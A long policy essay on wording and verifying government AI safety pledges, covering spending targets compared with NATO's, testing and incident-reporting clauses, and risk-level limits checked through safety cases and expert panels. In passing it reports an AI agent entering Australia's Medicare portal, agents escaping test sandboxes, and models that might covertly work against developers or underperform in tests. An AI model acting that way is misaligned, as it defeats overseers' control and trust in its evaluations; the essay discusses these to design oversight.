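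The computing time may still be a real addition. At a hypothetical list price of 4 per chip-hour, it comes to a million chip-hours, enough to run about 114 chips for a year. If a large customer would pay only 2 per chip-hour, the time is worth 2 million rather than 4 million. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, providing it cost the state little more than the electricity. The pledge should state the number of chip-hours rather than the list price, because that number is the same in each case.

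Whether the state broke its promise depends on the wording. "We will double our AI safety budget" leaves it a good defence. The following version does not:

> In each financial year from 2027–28 to 2030–31, the government will pay out at least 40 million in cash, at 2026–27 prices, for work that tests advanced AI models or studies how to prevent them from causing harm. Annex A lists the activities that count, which do not include general cybersecurity. The national AI safety institute will employ at least 60 full-time equivalent technical staff, averaged over each year. It will receive at least 1 million hours a year on the chip named in Annex B, or the equivalent on faster chips. The value of this computing time does not count towards the 40 million. Within nine months of the end of each year, the national audit office will publish the amounts provided that year and the amounts for 2026–27,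 using the same definitions for both.

Under this text, the invented state has paid out 24 million and is 16 million short of its pledge. Most governments would find the wording too long for a summit declaration, but most of it can go into an annex. A government that also refuses the annex probably wants to keep the definition open.

### NATO's spending targets

NATO's defence targets are among the longest-running and best documented tests of an input pledge between states. Defence ministers agreed in 2006 on a guideline of spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence, and leaders took it up in Wales in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. They wrote in the Wales declaration that allies would "aim to move towards" 2 per cent within a decade. As Janes observes, a country that increased its share at all was technically in compliance.

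The definition is much stricter than the pledge. NATO (2026) counts payments by national governments for their own armed forces, those of other allies or the alliance as a whole. It includes military pensions but excludes civil defence and war damage payments. Police and coast guards count only in proportion to the members who have military training and equipment, can serve under military command and could realistically deploy abroad. Aid from one ally to another counts only for the donor. NATO has published figures on a common definition since 1963, but warns that they may differ considerably from those in national budgets. AI safety spending has no similar common definition or published figures.

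For years most allies missed the target. According to Fox Business' *How much are NATO member countries spending on defense?*, three met it in 2014, nine in 2020, six in 2021 and seven in 2022. The rise in 2020 was probably due in part to the pandemic, which shrank GDP and so raised every country's spending as a share of it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the number rose to ten in 2023 and 23 in 2024. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) estimates that the European allies and Canada increased their spending by 33 per cent in real terms between 2014 and 2022, and by 54 per cent in the next three years. The war therefore seems to have raised spending more than the pledge did, although the pledge gave Washington a number to use in pressing the others.

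In March 2026 NATO (2026) announced that every ally had reported spending at least 2 per cent of GDP on defence for 2025. By July, new figures put some allies below that level. Reuters' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026) listed Albania at 1.48 per cent, Slovenia at 1.57 and the Czech Republic at 1.86. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) explains that the new figures used data on actual spending, while the old ones used spending plans. Albania's share was at least a quarter lower than reported. The common definition exposed the shortfall, but more than three months after the announcement.

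By then the allies had a new target. At The Hague in 2025 they committed to spending 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, although Spain obtained an exemption. The declaration (NATO, 2025) dropped the phrase "aim to move towards". It requires allies to spend at least 3.5 per cent on core defence, under the common definition, and to produce annual plans that show a credible path. Up to 1.5 per cent can be related spending, such as on critical infrastructure, civil preparedness, innovation and the defence industry. Some spending that the common definition excludes can therefore still count towards the 5 per cent.

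NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) expected 17 allies to meet the looser 1.5 per cent guideline in 2026 and five to meet the 3.5 per cent one. This is what one would expect if governments had relabelled spending, but it does not prove that they did, because 1.5 per cent is a lower bar and many of them were already paying for roads, networks and civil preparedness. Outsiders will find it hard to tell, since ICDS says that NATO's official spending figures do not cover progress on the 1.5 per cent.

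The main objection to these targets is that they measure spending rather than military capability. Spending on pensions raises the share of GDP that a country devotes to defence without adding usable soldiers. CSIS holds that spending on equipment adds more to fighting power than spending on personnel, yet personnel still took 35 per cent of the average ally's budget in 2025, down from almost 60 per cent in 2014. Spending on equipment can also fail to produce capability, as with Germany's cancelled F-126 frigate project. NATO has in effect accepted the objection. In 2014 it added a second guideline, that 20 per cent of defence spending should go to major equipment and related research. Before the Ankara summit of July 2026, NATO (2026) said that allies should demonstrate how they were turning their commitments into stronger forces. Norway will spend more than 3 per cent of GDP on core defence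 in 2026, but ICDS expects it to be the only ally to miss the equipment guideline.

The argument for a spending target is that spending is the one figure all the allies can check. NATO also sets capability targets, which are closer to what matters, but their details are largely secret, and few outsiders have the access and expertise to judge whether a brigade is ready to fight. A spending share is public, and NATO calculates it the same way for every member. NATO describes the old 2 per cent guideline as an indicator of "political resolve", which is a more modest claim than calling it a measure of military strength. It measured resolve fairly well, because it showed every year which governments were spending less than they had agreed to.

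## Writing and checking a pledge to test and report

A government that wants models tested has to promise the testing itself, and that promise needs more detail than a promise of money. Once a government has defined AI safety spending and pledged a sum, such as 40 million, an auditor knows most of what to look for. A pledge that says only "We will test advanced models" leaves open which models, which tests, who runs them and what happens when a model fails.

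### The seven parts of a clause

A process pledge is fully checkable if it settles seven points.

| Part | Question to settle | What can happen if the clause leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event starts the duty? | No model ever qualifies |
| Act | What exactly must someone do? | A meeting with the developer passes for an evaluation |
| Actor | Who must do it? | Each body waits for another |
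| Depth | How thorough must the work be? | An afternoon of questions passes for a test |
| Deadline | By when, counted from what? | The result arrives after the release |
| Recipient | Who receives the result? | The report stays in a drawer |
| Consequence | What follows from a bad finding? | A dangerous model goes on sale with its paperwork complete |

Suppose a government has promised to "ensure appropriate testing of advanced AI models and report serious risks". With all seven parts, the clause could read as follows:

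> Before a developer listed in Annex A gives customers or the public access to a new model, the national AI safety institute will run the tests in Annex B on it. The institute will spend at least 400 hours of specialists' time on each model. For half of that time the model's safeguards will be off, and the testers will have every tool that users will have. The institute will finish within 30 days of receiving the model. Within another seven days, it will send the full results to the regulator and to the other signatories' institutes, and publish a summary. If a model exceeds a danger threshold set in Annex B, the regulator will forbid its release until a new test shows that the developer has removed the danger.

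The numbers are invented. The clause works only if a law requires developers to hand over their models and wait for the result. A government without such a law should promise to pass one first.

The depth of testing is probably the hardest part of the pledge to word. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may agree once an attacker has removed its safeguards, and one that fails a task unaided may succeed with a search engine and ten attempts. Elicitation is the testers' term for the effort and tools they use to bring out what a model can do. Almost any model looks safe if testers do too little of it. The number of hours specialists spend is a crude measure of elicitation, but an outsider can check it.

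A government unwilling to make a ban the consequence could instead promise that a minister will decide in writing, within 14 days, whether to allow the release. The minister could still approve a dangerous model, but everyone would know who had decided.

A badly chosen trigger can mean that a clause never applies. The voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in July 2023 covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). A company whose models never surpassed that level would never have had to do anything. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. A duty triggered by release can also come too late. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began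 during a developer's own tests, so a clause meant to prevent a similar attack needs an earlier trigger, such as the first time the developer runs a model as an agent.

Few governments have come close to this standard. The Paris Call's clauses on testing and reporting, for example, all lack a deadline.

### When the clock starts

For incident reports, the event that starts the deadline period can matter more than the number of days allowed. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, which was 84 days after the access but 10 to 40 days after the discovery, depending on the date in August.

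If a rule had required a report within 30 days, OpenAI's compliance would have depended on when the 30 days started. Its notice would have been 54 days late if they started at the access, but on time if they started at the discovery and OpenAI found out on or after 11 August.

Neither starting point works well alone. If the clock starts at the access, a developer can be in breach before it could have known about the incident. If it starts at discovery, a developer gains time by not looking, and one that never checks its agents' logs may never have to report anything. A drafter can avoid both problems by requiring developers to review the logs of all agents at least every 14 days and to report within three days of discovery. In the Medicare case, the review would have been due by 2 July and the report by 5 July, more than nine weeks before the actual notice. This assumes that the review would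 have caught the intrusion, which depends on how well the developer carried it out.

The clause also has to define discovery. The day an engineer first sees the alert is a better starting point than the day the developer's lawyers conclude that the incident was serious, because the alert leaves a dated record and the developer cannot easily postpone it. A developer might prefer the lawyers' date, which can be weeks later.

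When an incident crosses a border, it also matters who receives the report. If OpenAI had owed a report only to the American government, Australia would have learned of the intrusion only if that government passed the report on. States that make such a pledge together therefore need to set themselves a deadline, such as two days, for warning the government whose systems an agent has entered.

### Making developers manage their own risks

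The model clause above works only if the state knows which dangers to test for. Under management-based regulation, the state can know much less, because the regulator requires each firm to find its own risks, plan how to control them, follow the plan and keep records that prove it. An AI developer would write down what a system is for and how it might fail or cause harm. It would then set procedures for its engineers, monitor the results, correct what went wrong and repeat the process. Inspectors or outside auditors could examine the plan and the records. Governments already regulate food safety and the security of chemical plants this way, because factories differ too much for one set of instructions. The EU's AI Act does something similar for high-risk AI systems, whose providers must manage risks throughout the system's life.

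Cary Coglianese, a law professor, and Colton Crum, a computer scientist, argue that AI needs this approach because it is too varied for the alternatives. One alternative, a fixed design rule, works only if the regulator knows in advance which design is safe. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable, meant to prevent discrimination. A model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban may even stop developers from detecting that it does.

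The other alternative is a uniform performance test, which leaves the design to the firm and checks the result. Coglianese and Crum accept this for AI with one narrow task, such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, which can take the same test as any other brakes. But a general-purpose model has many uses, and its harmful outputs can be too numerous to list, too hard to define or impossible for an outsider to monitor. In a companion chapter, *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), they compare such models to a Swiss army knife, whose maker cannot foresee everything buyers will do with it. They also doubt that making firms pay for harm afterwards would work well, because that also depends on monitoring and enforcement. The remaining option is for the developer, who knows the model best, to search for its dangers under supervision.

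A developer can produce a long risk register, hold the required meetings, and still release the model it would have released anyway. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may "go through the motions". In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese adds that a firm may take its duties seriously at first but later let them decay into "rote paperwork exercises".

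Coglianese and Crum reply that regulators or third parties must audit the firms, with access to information about how a model was trained and how it runs, and that regulators must learn to judge what they find. They suggest that this might have helped in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing the road at night. An outside reviewer of the company's plan could perhaps have asked for more testing in the dark. They also accept fixed rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to respond to a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line.

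This reply is right about what is needed, but auditors can follow procedures without checking properly too, especially if the firm they audit chooses and pays them. The argument from variety is also weaker against a pledge about one known danger. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons need not cover its other uses, and the state can set that test itself.

If a government instead chooses a general duty to manage risks, it should also promise actions of its own, such as "The regulator will audit every listed developer once a year, repeat a sample of its tests and publish what it finds." Outsiders can then hold the government to that promise.

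### Four levels of proof

A government can offer four levels of proof that it kept a process pledge, each stronger than the last.

| What the government can prove | Record or visit that shows it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The rule exists | the law, or the published test protocol, with the date it took effect | nobody follows it |
| Someone performed the act | dated test reports, matched against a list of every model released | the test was superficial |
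| They performed it well | raw test records, a visit to watch a test, and outside specialists' repeat of a sample | nobody used the result |
| Someone acted on the finding | a written decision, a delayed release or changed safeguards, and a second test of the altered model | the test missed another danger |

To prove that the promised testing took place, a government needs the full list of models as well as the test reports. At one evaluation per model, a hundred evaluations would cover every model if developers released a hundred, but only a third of them if they released three hundred. One demanding check of the testing's quality is for auditors to plant a dangerous ability in a model and see whether the institute's testers find it without being told it is there.

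Reports from governments and the bodies they set up usually show only that a rule exists and that someone carried out the promised act. These are the easiest things to prove, because the government already has the law and the list of tests on file. Judging the quality of the tests requires scarce specialists and access to a model that the developer controls. Publishing a detailed account of how testers got a model to design a weapon would also be a security risk, because it would help others do the same. Evidence of how the government responded to the results can be embarrassing, because it may show that a minister knew about a danger and allowed the release. Security justifies withholding some details from the public, but a government can still show the full file to another signatory's institute.

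States have accepted closer scrutiny in other fields. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention requires its members to punish companies and individuals who bribe foreign officials. Members review one another in two phases, according to Infokava's *Ukraine joins the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (2026). Experts first check whether a country's laws meet the convention's standards, then whether its authorities investigate cases, bring them to court and obtain penalties against companies. The reports are public, and the country under review cannot block them. The OECD cannot enforce the convention, so a similar review of AI testing would not require states to give up much sovereignty, though they would have to let foreign specialists see how their institutes work.

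### Sixteen companies and the White House

The White House commitments provide the most detailed evidence of how well companies keep voluntary promises to test and report. Fifteen companies made the same eight commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), sharing information about risks and reporting publicly on what their models can do. Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. A company got a point for each indicator that the documents showed it had met.

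The reported average was 53 per cent and the median was 50. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45. Apple had the least time between signing and the cut-off, about five months.

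These figures measure visible compliance. A zero means the search found too little public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so some companies may have done more than their scores show. The commitment on marking AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no models for generating them passed automatically. The average among the eight companies that did make such models was 84 per cent.

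The lowest average was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. It is given as 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results section. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none met all three indicators, which limits the average to at most 20.8 per cent. A low score is less damning here than elsewhere, because a company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail.

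The results on information sharing are the most useful for a government. All 16 companies passed the indicator for joining a forum where companies share information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the American AI safety institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the indicator for sharing information with the government, because of their agreements with the institute. If a government asks for "information sharing", most companies may do no more than join a forum.

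Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and disagreed in almost a quarter of the 480 cases. They traced much of this disagreement to the vague wording of the text and to differences in what companies had published. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. If two careful readers of the same documents disagree this often about whether a company kept its promise, the company can easily argue that it did.

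Wang and colleagues cannot show how much of this conduct the commitments caused. They suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the text better. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor the companies. If each company had reported its practices when it signed, later researchers would have had a baseline. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that specify what evidence counts as completion, address companies according to their role, and require a public report, for example after six months.

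### What governments have set up themselves

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, went further than the White House by creating a reporting system. Its Hiroshima Process, launched under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. In 2024 the G7 governments asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The resulting questionnaire opened in February 2025. It covers subjects including risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page.

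The governments therefore delivered the mechanism they had asked for, but few companies used it at first. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced reports from 19 organisations, and *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed 20. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said that 25 companies had reported by the end of the first year, according to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*.

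The OECD also "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports before publishing them in full, so an outsider can establish that a company filed a report, but not that its contents are true. The questionnaire specifies the act and the recipient but has no trigger, because participation is voluntary. A company that reports poor practices faces no consequence except bad publicity.

In May 2026 the OECD released a second version of the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which is easier for small firms and covers companies that use AI models made by others. More than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). Alliancy notes that the new version has more closed questions. That makes answers easier to compare, but a "yes" to "Do you test for dangerous capabilities?" reveals very little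 about how thorough the testing is. The OECD (2026) invites companies to update their reports every year, and set 1 September as the cut-off for its next review. It has since begun to publish its analyses, starting with *Inside AI risk management* and then *Governing agentic AI*. Such analyses can show what companies claim to do and how their claims differ, but without access to the companies, the OECD cannot show what they actually do.

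A binding treaty should do better. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened one on AI for signature in September 2024. According to the Council, the treaty requires parties to assess and reassess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to act to prevent or reduce harm. By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed it, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

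According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), the convention enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, so four more parties have to ratify, including at least three Council members. Until then, signatories have only a general duty under treaty law not to defeat the convention's object and purpose. Portfolio cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the result "expressive hard law" because it is binding in form but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments have already gained a reputation for supporting the convention, and ratifying it would add work at home and scrutiny abroad.

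The convention would have limited value for AI safety even if it were in force. It does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so much of what frontier developers do before a release could fall outside it. A conference of the parties, made up of the governments' own representatives, would assess how far each state had implemented the rules and make recommendations. Portfolio points out that the conference would not be a court and could not impose penalties. But it could ask states for more than a copy of the law, which no one can do at present.

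The channel for AI incidents between the United States and China is at an even earlier stage. In September 2026, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency mechanism under which each country would notify the other of serious AI incidents, to keep an incident or a misunderstanding from growing into a security crisis. The mechanism was not yet operating in mid-November, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA, and Bessent said the two sides would use the talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other.

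Neither government had broken its word, because neither had publicly named a date. The public also doesn't know what counts as a serious incident, how soon a warning must follow, or which office has to receive it. Once those points are settled, the two sides could easily prove that the channel works by exchanging a test message every week and publishing the dates, without revealing anything about their AI systems. In the meantime, they have relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, which is slow when one country needs to tell the other that an AI agent has just broken into its computers.

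## Writing and checking a pledge to keep risk below a level

A warning channel can work perfectly without making an incident any less likely. A risk-level pledge deals with the likelihood itself and leaves the state free to choose how to limit it. No state appears to have made such a pledge about AI. "We will keep the risk of an AI catastrophe low" would not be one, because no fact would show a breach. A version that a state could break might read:

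> For each calendar year from 2028 to 2032, the probability that the activity of covered AI systems in that year causes a mass-casualty event will be below 1 in 1,000. A mass-casualty event kills at least 1,000 people, anywhere in the world, within five years of that activity. A covered system is one that was trained in the country, runs on computers there or can be used by people there. A system causes an event if it contributed to the event and the event would not have happened without help from AI. Before each year and before each release of a new frontier model, a panel appointed by the national academy of sciences will publish an estimate of the probability, with its reasoning and each member's own figure. The state breaks this pledge if, at any time in the year, the mean of the members' latest figures is 1 in 1,000 or higher, whatever the state has done to reduce the risk.

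The clause specifies the harm, the probability, the time period, the population and the systems covered. A careless choice on any of these can make the pledge meaningless.

Under this wording, an event that kills a thousand people and one that kills ten million count the same. Regulators in other industries often avoid this by setting several levels, with lower probabilities for larger numbers of deaths, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A state could add a limit of 1 in a million for events that kill at least a million people. The range of causes also matters, because a limit for biological attacks alone does not cover cyberattacks. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. The industry later moved to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which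 is about the same in total.

A yearly period suits annual reporting, but a group that starts building a weapon with a model's help in 2028 may not kill anyone until 2031. The clause therefore assigns deaths to the year in which the system helped. It covers deaths in any country because a state that counted only deaths at home could meet its pledge by shifting the risk abroad. A model trained in one country, run in a second and used in a third would fall under all three states' pledges, so none of them could pass responsibility to another. The permitted risks still add up across states. If twenty states each had their own systems and each stayed just under 1 in 1,000, the probability of at least one event would be close to 2 per cent a year.

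The sentence on causation stops each state from excusing the risk from its own model by arguing that terrorists would otherwise have used the other state's. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar problem among developers. They generally prefer to measure how much AI adds to an existing risk, such as cyberattacks, but point out that someone then has to decide whether the starting level includes competitors' systems. If it does, each developer can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

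The level of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and choosing a real one is a political decision. Most regulators seem to have copied their levels from other industries or countries, and those levels vary enormously. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that a British body accepted a yearly probability of 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous substances, while the Swiss environment office accepted 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. Copying a level can also go wrong when the new risk affects far more people. Many regulators allow each person a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, which averages one death every twenty years among 50,000 people living near a chemical plant, but 8,000 deaths every year among the world's eight billion people, all of whom an AI system might reach.

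### What a clean record can show

The obvious way to check the pledge is to wait and see whether the event happens. If the event has the same probability *p* every year, and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* years without the event, the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is more than about thirty.

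| Years without the event | Upper bound on the yearly probability | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The Bletchley summit was about three years ago, and even a perfect record since then would not by itself rule out a 60 per cent yearly probability of an event. That figure is surely far too high, but people who think so are relying on something other than the record. A state would need about 3,000 event-free years to show from experience alone that the yearly probability had stayed below 1 in 1,000.

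The risk would also have to stay the same from year to year, but AI models change several times a year. Combining the records of twenty states over ten years would give 200 state-years and a bound of 1.5 per cent on the yearly risk, but only if the states' risks were independent. People in many countries use the same few models, so the risks are probably linked, and combining records helps less than it would if they were independent.

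A clean record also barely distinguishes a state that keeps its pledge from one that breaks it badly. If the yearly probability of the event is 1 in 1,000, the chance of ten years without it is 99 per cent. At 1 in 100, ten times the permitted level, the chance is still 90 per cent. A catastrophe would be much better evidence, since it is almost ten times as likely over those ten years at the higher probability, but it would kill at least a thousand people.

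### Reactors and aircraft

Other industries use far stricter numbers. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between two such levels, operators are usually required to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

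These industries have many similar units. Four hundred reactors of similar design would accumulate 3,000 reactor-years in seven and a half years. Yet even aviation could hardly confirm a rate of one in a billion per flight hour from accident records alone. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to accumulate the three billion accident-free hours that the 3/*n* rule requires.

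Engineers can estimate very small risks by calculating from the parts, because they know the main ways in which an aircraft fails. Suppose it crashes only if three separate systems fail in the same hour, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. Engineers can show that a single system meets its target with 3,000 failure-free hours on a test bench, or about four months. The calculation underestimates the risk if one cause, such as volcanic ash, can stop all three.

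AI developers also use several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes four, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. This is sensible, but nobody can work out the overall risk simply by multiplying the layers' failure rates. Unlike an aircraft part, a model that is trying to escape can look for a way through each layer in turn, and what it learns at the first may help it at the second. OpenAI says the attack on Hugging Face showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which means running its models in closed environments.

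### Incident counts and expert panels

Large disasters are too rare to count, so a state might count smaller incidents and near misses. These counts help improve risk estimates, but they make a bad target. Suppose 50 AI agents break out of their test environments in one country and 100 in another. The first government requires careful log reviews and finds 40 of its cases, while the second finds five. The second country appears eight times as safe, although it had twice as many escapes. If both governments had pledged to halve reported incidents, they could comply most easily by reviewing fewer logs.

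NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports OpenAI's argument that differing definitions of AI incidents also make risks harder to compare across countries, and its suggestion of common severity levels and reporting thresholds. Common definitions would not help with incidents that nobody found, but auditors could estimate how many were missed by staging some harmless ones. If they stage 20 and the first government detects 16, its detection rate is about 80 per cent, and its 40 reports suggest a true total of about 50.

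A developer's candour can be used against it even without a pledge. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. His filing used OpenAI's statements about the dangers of AI as evidence, according to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A developer's lawyers might conclude that it should say less. A state that wants honest reports should therefore punish concealment much more severely than a reported incident.

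Expert panels can consider dangers that have not yet caused incidents, but their members have little data to work with. Koessler and colleagues add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who might want to cause harm. Estimates that depend so heavily on judgment can easily differ by a factor of 100 or more. If a panel of five gave estimates of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 20, the median of 1 in 2,000 would satisfy the specimen clause, but the mean of about 1 in 80 would be twelve times its limit.

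If a pledge does not specify how to average the panel's estimates, the government can choose the method that gives the result it wants after seeing them. The specimen clause uses the mean so that if one of the five members notices a danger the others missed, that member's estimate still affects the result. The disadvantage is that one member who exaggerates the risk can put a state in breach. Whoever appoints the panel can also influence the result, so the clause does not let the government appoint it.

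### Risk models

A risk model breaks an accident or attack into steps and estimates each one. For a biological attack, the steps could be having the idea, acquiring the material, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Koessler and colleagues suggest regulators can require developers to assign the steps to different assessors, so that no single assessor can easily manipulate the total.

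Small disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the overall risk. Suppose the assessors agree only that a group that reaches any of the five steps has a 10 to 30 per cent chance of completing it. The group's overall chance of success is then between 1 in 100,000, at 10 per cent for every step, and about 1 in 400, at 30 per cent. If one such group tries each year, the risk could be well below a state's limit of 1 in 1,000 or more than twice that limit.

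A model also leaves out any path that its builders did not think of. Koessler and colleagues think a complete model is extremely difficult to build for a general-purpose technology, and expect early models to cover a few key scenarios. The total from such a model will probably be too low, so a state should not compare it directly with a limit that covers every cause. The state should say which scenarios the model includes and leave a margin for the rest.

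### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument starts from a main claim, such as "this model's release keeps the risk of a mass-casualty event below the limit", and breaks it into smaller claims that tests or other evidence can support. These might include claims that the model cannot help to make a weapon and that thieves cannot steal it. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but in March 2026 Feakins and colleagues still called the debate about using them for frontier AI "nascent".

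*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" and not posing "unacceptable risk" as the same thing, so the definition of "safe enough" depends on what level of risk counts as acceptable. A state that requires safety cases without setting that level leaves the choice to the developer.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

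Much of the proposal sets out who can object to a training run. According to the Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member writes a dissenting report challenging the argument, and the training team must answer it. A research chief, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument holds, and training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. These are good procedures, and a government could promise to require them, but that would be a process pledge because none of them sets a maximum level of risk.

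The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines also leave out internal and external deployment. Thezvi thought full implementation would be a great improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. In its November post, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next.

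Outsiders have begun to test some of the claims. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess, among other claims, whether strong tests fail to bring out such behaviour. By the 3/*n* rule, if testers see no such behaviour in 1,000 independent trials, the upper bound on its rate is 0.3 per cent per trial. At that rate, a model that carries out a million tasks a day could misbehave 3,000 times a day.

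That calculation is also valid only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In its sketches of possible safety cases, Anthropic imagines a model that might deliberately underperform in tests. If developers cannot rule this out, clean test results are much weaker evidence.

Apollo may publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. A state that relies on safety cases should give its own reviewers at least this much freedom, and should let them see the removed parts.

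### The thresholds promised in Seoul

Governments came closest to agreeing on a level of risk in May 2024. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers at the AI Seoul Summit declared that they intended to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". These risks included help with building biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. MLex (2024) also lists models that find ways to evade human oversight.

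This was a process pledge. The ministers could have kept it by publishing a threshold, even if every country's AI systems were already above it. They were supposed to define the thresholds at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but TVC News (2025) reported that the summit moved away from that goal. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. President Macron, the host, also gave a strongly pro-business speech. The United States and Britain did not sign the final statement, and Britain complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance. No shared threshold appears to have followed.

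The failure also left a gap in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which sixteen companies set their own thresholds for intolerable risk. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), these thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that the companies' home governments have joined. If the ministers had agreed on a level, the companies would already have accepted that their own thresholds should match it. One of the sixteen, Zhipu.ai, is Chinese, so the level might have had some influence even in a country outside the agreement.

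Companies may define their thresholds by estimated risk or by other factors, including what a model can do, but it must be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, so they suit this requirement better. By mid-2024, the leading companies were increasingly setting capability thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether these kept risk at an acceptable level.

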